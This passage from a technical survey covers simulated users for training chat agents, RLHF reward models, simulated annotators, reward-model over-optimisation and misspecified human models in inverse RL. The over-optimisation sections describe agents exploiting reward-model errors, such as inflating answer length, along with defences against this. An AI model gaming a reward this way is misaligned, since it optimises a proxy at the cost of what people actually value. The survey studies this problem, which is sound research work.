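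WildBench tested the agents on 1,024 real WildChat conversations that the simulators had not seen. Each agent wrote the last reply, and other language models graded it against a checklist. The agent trained with plain role-play beat the untrained agent in 55.4% of cases. The win rate was 59.9% with real openings, 61.3% with real openings and personas, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned user. Most of the benefit therefore came from real messages, first in the opening and then in the later turns. Adding personas to real openings made no statistically significant difference.

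WildBench may overstate the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator because both are drawn from WildChat. The study with people avoids this problem but covers only writing, where WildBench showed some of the largest differences between the agents. In maths and coding, where success depends mostly on whether the agent can solve the problem, WildBench showed no significant difference between training with plain role-play and training with the fine-tuned simulator.

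Using a larger simulator produced better agents only if the simulator had been fine-tuned on human data. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona-based role-play with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting agents beat the untrained agent 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% before, and neither change was significant. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the agents won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. After fine-tuning, larger models predicted users' messages more accurately, whereas a more capable role-playing model may just write more fluently.

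The experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned user helped because it was realistic or because it was less predictable. Carroll and colleagues faced the same question with their Overcooked clones. All the simulators ran at the same temperature, but a model trained on thousands of people's messages still varies more in what it writes. The small effect of personas suggests that variety alone was not enough, though the personas came from a hand-made list and may not have added much variety.

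### Why CollabLLM found gains with people

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes training an agent in conversations with a language model prompted to act as the user. The method scores each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and estimating how much the reply contributes in the long run. In a study with 201 people, the trained agent raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

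The role-play prompt can't explain why the results differ, because Suh and colleagues copied it from *CollabLLM*. They also followed *CollabLLM*'s procedure for the study with people. They argue that earlier projects looked successful because those projects tested agents with the same simulated users they had used in training. This may account for some of the earlier automatic results, but not for the gains reported by 201 people in *CollabLLM*'s study. A more capable model playing the user is also an unlikely explanation, since larger models in that role did not produce better agents in Suh and colleagues' experiments.

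The reward is a more plausible cause. Suh and colleagues gave each conversation a single score, while *CollabLLM* estimated the long-term value of individual replies. The shared prompt instructs the simulated user to start with vague or incomplete requests and let the AI ask for clarification. This gives the agent a reason to ask, however unrealistic the simulated user may be in other ways. A reward based on long-term value can credit a clarifying question for a better result several turns later, whereas a single score for the conversation credits every reply equally.

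The choice of outcome measure may also have affected the result. When people choose between two replies at every turn, a clarifying question may lose to a complete draft, even if the question would have saved time overall. Satisfaction and time spent are better measures of that benefit.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. Suh and colleagues' confidence interval for the role-play-trained agent extends to almost 55%, and that agent's small advantage over the untrained agent on WildBench was statistically significant. To find the cause of the disagreement, researchers would have to train one agent with each combination of the two rewards and the two kinds of simulated user, and have the same people judge all four.

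### Training with users who leave things out

The toy case suggests that if simulated users say too much, the agent should be trained with users who say less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*. Prompting for a vaguer customer may also change the customer's goals and behavior, so they let a cooperative simulated customer write its replies as usual, then replaced each sentence with the word "inaudible" with a probability of 0, 20% or 40%. The customer was not told which sentences were missing and carried on as if the agent had received everything.

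The researchers trained small Qwen agents on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, which involves booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The success rates of the agents with 4 billion parameters were:

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
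| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse when sentences were missing from the simulated user's replies, and training with these masked replies did not reliably help. On τ²-bench, the agents trained this way did slightly worse with masked replies than the agent trained only on complete ones, and 7 to 9 points worse with complete replies. On ToolWOZ, the best of them was 2.5 points ahead of that agent, but three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points. Rotating between levels of masking, or increasing it gradually, made no clear difference either.

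A prompt warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a masked reply on ToolWOZ, but its success rate barely changed. The researchers then took 150 conversations in which masking seemed to have removed a detail the task needed, and replayed them from that point. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a closer check. Asking whenever any sentence was missing recovered only 12%. Most agents in the toy case would face the same difficulty, because the best policy there requires the agent to recognise when a missing detail matters. Bao and colleagues' agents were poor at this and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received.

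Masking also makes it harder to learn from the outcome. The agent may do everything right and still fail because the date of a booking happened to disappear. The standard algorithm credits every turn of a conversation equally, so a useful question and a pointless repeated search receive the same credit. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, compares turns taken in similar situations. Before each action, the agent writes a short hidden note on what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. The algorithm groups turns from different attempts at a task if their notes show the same known details, pending action and last tool result. For a turn t in a conversation that ends at turn T with reward R, it calculates

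G = γ^(T − t) R,

where γ is 0.95, so that turns closer to success count for more. It then adds to the conversation's overall credit the amount

(G − average G in the group) / σ,

where σ is the spread of rewards for the task. If two attempts both lack the date, and one asks for it and succeeds while the other repeats a failed search, the question now receives more credit.

With 40% of sentences masked in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%. But an agent trained by STAGPO with complete replies reached 80.8% in the same test. Agents with 2 billion parameters reached 76.8% after training with masked replies and 72.9% after training with complete ones. Better credit assignment thus seems to account for most of the larger agent's gain, with masked practice adding a few points at most. The notes did not help by themselves,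 since small agents that wrote them but learned by the standard algorithm did no better than agents that wrote none.

These results don't rule out training with difficult users. The agent that practised with MIMESIS, whose customers are difficult in many other ways, did improve with unfamiliar simulators. Masking also differs from ordinary omission. An agent can see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, but it gets no such sign when a person forgets to mention a dietary restriction. Bao and colleagues tested only small agents and no human users, and trained several configurations only once.

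### Personas fitted to human conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses human conversations to decide which difficult users to include. Its method, Persona Policies, adds instructions to a simulated user's prompt to change how the user communicates without changing the task. A program writes ten personas for each task, and a language model repeatedly edits the program. The program's first version varies how terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous the users are, but later versions can replace these traits.

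The researchers score each version by running the simulated conversations and measuring 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. The score is

λ_h × human-likeness + λ_b × coverage,

where the two weights add up to 1. Human-likeness is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a conversation involved a real person. Coverage is high if every human conversation has a similar simulated one and every simulated conversation has a similar human one.

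The search measures coverage partly because, with the classifier score alone, it might find unnatural behaviour that the classifier mislabels as human. Such behaviour would usually be far from any real conversation and so lower the coverage score. But both measures rely on the same 19 features, so neither would detect oddities that those features miss. As a separate check, human annotators in a blind test judged the simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as standard simulated users.

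The researchers also fine-tuned agents on conversations with these users and tested the agents with people. Task success rose by 23% over the default baselines. This is more encouraging than the small effect of personas in Suh and colleagues' experiments, where the personas were not fitted to human behaviour. The tasks and training methods also differed, so the fitting may not fully explain the better result. For the customer-service tasks, the fitting used 495 reference conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, far fewer than the 269,000 used to fine-tune Suh and colleagues' simulator.

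The people in those 495 conversations talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2, while the simulated users talked to one based on Google's Gemma 4. The search therefore assumes that people would behave much the same way with a different agent. Testing this would require new conversations between people and the trained agent.

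## Preference labels, reward models and simulated annotators

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for everything the agent does, but Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare two clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. RLHF therefore collects comparisons and converts them into scores, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

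### From comparisons to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people pick A 73% of the time. A lead of 3 points raises this to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Conversely, if 73 people out of 100 pick A, the two scores must differ by log(73/27) ≈ 1. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other.

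A reward model for a chatbot is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over all the comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

The formula gives the same result for 100 people who each pick A 73% of the time and for a group in which 73 always prefer A and 27 always prefer B. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. With a gap of 10 points, a person should pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Other false assumptions about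 how people choose can do more harm, because they give the agent the wrong goal.

### A simulated person who only judges

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human rater. Of the two jobs a simulated human can do, judging answers and writing replies, it does only the first.

A reward model also becomes less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, as a behaviour clone does. As training changes the agent, its answers look less like those in the recorded comparisons, and RL can exploit the resulting errors in the reward model's scores.

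The usual safeguard is the penalty for straying from the starting model. For a prompt x, an answer y and a starting policy π₀, the agent maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

averaged over the agent's own answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If the agent becomes 20 times as likely to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 3.0, and with λ = 0.1 that answer loses 0.3 points of reward.

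The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7 times as likely relative to the others. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits the size of a change whether or not people would like it, so it holds back real improvements as well as exploitation of the reward model's errors.

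### Real labels and synthetic ones

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors' labels usually worked nearly as well as synthetic labels from a program that judged clips by their true score. In the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, they worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing.

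Human labels worked better than the program's in two cases. In the first, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk. The second was the racing game Enduro, where an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained by the same RL algorithm on the true score. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Still, these cases show that human labels can give an agent useful guidance that the score doesn't.

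Later simulated annotators reproduced the noise but not the hints. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a simulated teacher that compares two clips, A and B, in four steps:

1. If neither clip earns enough true reward, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks A with probability σ(k(R_A − R_B)), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t. Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps.
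4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

A high k makes the teacher's choices consistent. When γ is below 1, those choices depend mostly on the end of the clip. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value.

Lee and colleagues gave the teacher one flaw at a time and trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The two algorithms they tested often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, either because 10% of its answers were reversed or because k was low. Skips and ties did little harm. On the harder walking task, agents trained with them did better than agents trained by a teacher that always picked the better clip.

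These teachers became a standard test, and *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, also uses them. But Lee and colleagues chose the flaws by hand and did not check them against people's answers. A teacher that reverses 10% of its choices at random still gives the right answer 90% of the time on every pair, so enough labels will reveal the true order, whereas a person who is always impressed by fast movement will repeat the same error however many labels they give.

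### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

Written answers have no true score from which a program could derive preferences, but a language model can compare them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses these simulated comparisons to test training methods. A thousand of them cost $6, compared with about $300 for a thousand from crowdworkers.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Yet agents trained on human labels improved for a while and then got worse as their reward-model scores kept rising, while agents trained on GPT-4's labels didn't get worse. With GPT-4's labels, drawing 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest score also looked much better than RL, although people had found the opposite.

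GPT-4's labels were apparently too consistent to produce the decline. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single label differed from the majority of three others, which was 35% for people and 10% for GPT-4. They then created 13 simulated annotators, using several language models and different prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. This raised the disagreement rate to 43%, and the decline appeared. The random reversals alone seemed enough to cause it, though it was strongest when they were combined with the varied annotators.

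Reversing a quarter of the labels at random does not change which answer wins most often. If annotators prefer A 80% of the time, A still wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the noisy labels. But every preference moves closer to an even split, so the same number of labels produces a less accurate reward model, with more errors for the agent to exploit.

To test the whole system, the researchers trained and evaluated agents once with simulated annotators and once with people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.94 without some very strong and very weak models that the team had not trained, which are easy to rank. The largest disagreement was over ChatGPT, which simulated annotators placed well above the best RL-trained agent and people placed slightly below it. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both kinds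 of annotator tended to favour long ones.

A simulator that ranks methods well may still be a poor source of training labels. The table gives the share of comparisons that agents won against an older OpenAI model, with people as judges:

| Source of the training labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
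| People | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that realistic, noisy simulated annotators are better for choosing a method and a single consistent one is better for training the final agent. Noise alone cannot explain the differences between the agents, because human annotators were nearly as inconsistent as the 13 simulated ones and their labels produced the best agent. Those labels probably contained information about the crowdworkers' tastes that GPT-4 lacked. The judges also came from the same small pool of crowdworkers, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with their own judgements.

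### AI feedback and the people it represents

Most developers who use AI feedback want a better agent, not a realistic simulation of raters. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. Dubois and colleagues point out that the method adds no artificial noise. Reinforcement learning with AI-generated labels is often called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

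*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer A to B and the probability that the AI judge does. By that definition, even AlpacaFarm's random label reversals are a bias, since they turn an 80% preference into a 65% one. A difference is more serious when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer but the judge prefers it only 40% of the time, the reward model learns to favour the longer one, and more labels from the judge make this more certain.

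Agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors are random or all in one direction. They also remain modest. In an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time and did better than chance for 79.2% of buyers. The paper describes this accuracy as useful for a first check but too low to replace human evaluation. Comparing it with GPT-4's 65% in 2023 doesn't show whether judges have improved, because predicting one person's choices is a different task from matching a majority.

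Human preferences also vary between groups of raters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human labels. In data from public chatbot arenas, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, raters did not favour politeness, unlike raters elsewhere. They also showed little or no preference for less harmful answers. An AI judge that matches one group of raters well will therefore disagree with another.

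Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models favour. She gave each model survey questions together with each possible answer, and converted the scores into a distribution:

P(answer c | question q) = e^r(q, c) / Σ e^r(q, c′),

where the sum covers all possible answers c′. She then compared this distribution with the answers of different groups of people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' similarity to all participants in one international dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

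The models differed much less in which groups they matched best. In a set of American opinion surveys, the average correlation between their rankings of groups was 0.67, and it was higher for income (0.91) and political party (0.83). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some models also gave stereotyped answers the highest score in tests of social bias, and Elle found no evidence that describing the desired group in the prompt corrected such leanings.

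The rankings of groups are more informative than the overall similarity. A reward model with widely spread scores gives nearly all the probability to one answer, which lowers its similarity to a divided public even if it ranks the answers sensibly. It is also unclear how well scores for survey answers predict what an agent will learn to say in ordinary conversation.

AI feedback is also limited because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge. AlpacaFarm relied on a judge far more capable than the agents in training.

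### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators, because charting how an agent improves and then declines would have required an enormous number of human comparisons.

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an agent against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really getting better.

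They optimised in two ways. One was RL, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the agent writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the distance from the starting policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

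Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage that builds up later. In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

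Two kinds of error help explain these shapes. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent random noise, choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing lucky ones. If the noise and the gold score varied equally, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real. Such noise reduces the benefit but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

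With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and optimization did less damage. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The researchers tried only two sizes of agent. The larger one started from a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a higher gold score at any given distance, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

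The 2022 experiments did not yield a simple rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL distance, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

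√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the most an agent can learn from them is to select the best of those answers. If true scores follow a bell curve, the best answer's advantage over the average grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would then increase that advantage by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that K, the distance the agent is allowed to move, should rise by the same amount as log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies adding about 0.7 to K.

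The experiments clearly ruled out growth proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the agent directly to fit the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the 2022 curve for RL fitted the results well.

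### What a gold model leaves out

If u is how much people would really value an answer, g its gold score and r̂ its proxy score, the proxy's total error is

r̂ − u = (r̂ − g) + (g − u).

These experiments measure only the first part. If both the gold model and the proxy overrate long answers, both scores rise as the agent's answers grow longer, and the experiment records an improvement even if people are losing patience. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results might not transfer to real raters. Their gold model and proxies also shared the same basic design.

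A gold model is also far more consistent than a group of people. The 2022 model's labels never contradicted each other, and neither gold model represented raters who disagree because they want different things. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, and found the same general pattern. But they generated the noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the proxies were also based on, so their test doesn't cover people who choose in some other way.

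Real labels may not reflect what people want. A rater can choose an answer that only looks correct, and an agent can learn to produce such answers. This problem cannot occur with a gold model, because its scores are the only standard for what counts as a good answer.

Dubois and colleagues also observed the rise and fall with human labels and human judges, so it is not just a product of the synthetic set-up. The exact curves and the best stopping point are less certain. A developer who stops when a gold model's score peaks may already have passed the point that people would prefer.

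### Ensembles, fresh labels and other defences

Different reward models may make different mistakes, so developers can combine several into an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules for combining their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give an odd answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give an ordinary answer 1.5. The odd answer ranks higher under the first rule, by 2 to 1.5. The ordinary answer ranks higher under the second rule, and also under the third if a quarter of the variance is subtracted, which reduces the odd answer's score to 1.

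None of these rules helps if all five models overrate the same answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but did not eliminate it, because the models made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reliably indicate error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their mistakes. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. In B-Pref, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the harder walking task. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

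A more cautious approach subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from every score. This has strong mathematical guarantees, but according to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the usual way of calculating that uncertainty gives little guidance for large language models. *PIRA* (2025) argues that both main kinds of defence have drawbacks, because keeping the agent close to familiar answers leaves some of its potential unused, and many methods for making reward models more robust are complicated to apply.

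Fresh labels address the cause more directly because they cover the answers the agent gives now. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, their agent for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total amount of RL into m rounds, with new labels for each, should add β d log m to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

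Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the annotator. Over-optimisation shrank, but no procedure eliminated it, and with most procedures the gains tapered off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the agent from its original policy each round was safest, because an agent that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

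*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further and uses information from the agent to make small updates to the reward model throughout training. This can help the reward model keep up with the agent's changing answers, but it can't replace evidence about what people prefer. The benefit of new labels also depends on who provides them. If an AI judge overrates long answers, new labels from it will reinforce the agent's habit of writing them, whereas labels from people who have grown tired of long answers can correct it.

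## Why a false model of human choice gives the wrong goal

A reward model turns people's choices into scores by assuming that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. Any method that infers what people want from what they do needs an assumption about how they choose, because actions also depend on beliefs, habits and skill. If that assumption is false, more data can make the method more confident in the wrong goal.

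### The Boltzmann model

Ordinary RL starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. One of its standard assumptions is the Boltzmann model, in which a person takes action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, if they act as well as possible from then on. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best action more reliably.

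Suppose a commuter drives to work by the back roads on 90% of days and by the motorway on the rest. The back roads take 30 minutes and the motorway takes 20. With β = 1, the model implies

Q(back roads) − Q(motorway) = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

If each minute of driving lowers a route's value by 0.1, the back roads start 1 below the motorway. The commuter must therefore like something about them, perhaps the scenery, enough to add 3.2 to their value, which offsets 32 minutes of driving. A navigation system that learned this goal would send the commuter on scenic routes up to 32 minutes longer than the motorway.

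In fact, the commuter doesn't care about scenery. They believe that roadworks, which ended last month, still stretch the motorway drive to 52 minutes. The back roads therefore seem 22 minutes faster, an advantage of 2.2, which matches their choices. The system went wrong because it used the true driving times and attributed the difference to taste. It would make the same mistake with someone who took the back roads out of habit. Another year of recorded drives would only make it more confident in the 32-minute figure.

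*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example with a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead. The person heads for the only reward within that range, unaffected by a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearer reward can't be worth much less than the other. In the paper's experiments, using the Boltzmann model for everyone did far more harm than the irrationality itself. When the observer knew which bias the person had, some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

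### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

It may seem that a system could learn people's biases from their behaviour, along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and the planner p is the rule that turns wants into a policy, biases included. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. At least four pairs fit a commuter who always takes the back roads:

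| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | Likes the back roads and takes them |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | −R | Hates the back roads and takes them anyway |
| Indifferent, producing the same behaviour for any reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Greedy, taking the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |

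The second pair fits because the two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Watching the person for longer would not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also use an earlier theorem to show that the ambiguity can do harm. Whatever an agent does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

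Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner-reward pair. In every pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than a program for the policy alone. The indifferent and greedy pairs add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also changes the program's length very little, so simplicity is no help in distinguishing a person who wants R from one who wants the opposite.

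A realistic account of the person is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

The ambiguity is harmless in a simulated user that only has to act as people do, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. But it becomes dangerous when an agent pursues the inferred reward.

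People still judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will narrow the possibilities to reasonable ones. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want already rules out the anti-rational commuter. With that assumption, further evidence becomes useful. If the commuter switches to the motorway after hearing that the roadworks are over, a false belief explains their earlier choices better than a love of scenery.

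Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help identify their goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his manner that he has the better hand. Both goals explain the call, although they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from its code whether it called because it had calculated from the cards that it would probably win, or because it had judged from Bob's behaviour that it would probably lose. The observer would need to know what the variables in the code stand for, which would be much harder to establish for the signals in a human brain.

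### How much error an inference can tolerate

No developer will have a perfect model of human choice, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of its parameters, θ.

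A tiny error in the model of human choice can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes their preferences. A person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and one with θ near 1 prefers high numbers. The person follows the Boltzmann model with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, they give a billion times the usual weight to numbers in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees the person pick 1 and assumes the Boltzmann model will infer that θ is near 1, whereas a model that included the exception would put it near 0. The interval can be so narrow that the two models make almost identical predictions overall, yet the inferred reward is about as wrong as possible.

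Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a case for any set of recorded actions if the possible actions form a continuous range. They consider it unlikely in practice because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. A person with such a narrow quirk would also rarely reveal it.

The error stays bounded under a condition called strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve with a single peak, which bends downwards at a rate of at least c. If this holds for both the person and the model, and the data point to a single best θ, then

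expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

where the average covers the situations the person actually reaches. With c = 4 and a divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error in θ of about 0.1. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed error in θ requires a divergence four times smaller.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6, so the probability of going up has two peaks as θ varies.

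In the paper's experiments, better human models led to better inferences. Simulated people crossed a grid with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. Some of these people underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the human model produced only small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The experiments are better evidence than the theory, because the theoretical bound is very loose. For people who misjudge the risk, the upper bound on the divergence is at least 75,000 times the size of their misjudgement, while the value of the goal could only lie between 1 and 4.

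Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behaviour clone on the recordings and treated it as the true person. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play to the clone, the error in the inferred pad position fell. This test was favourable because every step moved the assumed model directly towards the clone, whereas a real improvement to a human model might correct one bias and leave another in place.

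In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are close together but lead to opposite behaviour, whereas rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but can lead to the same behaviour. They instead use a distance that is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the reward.

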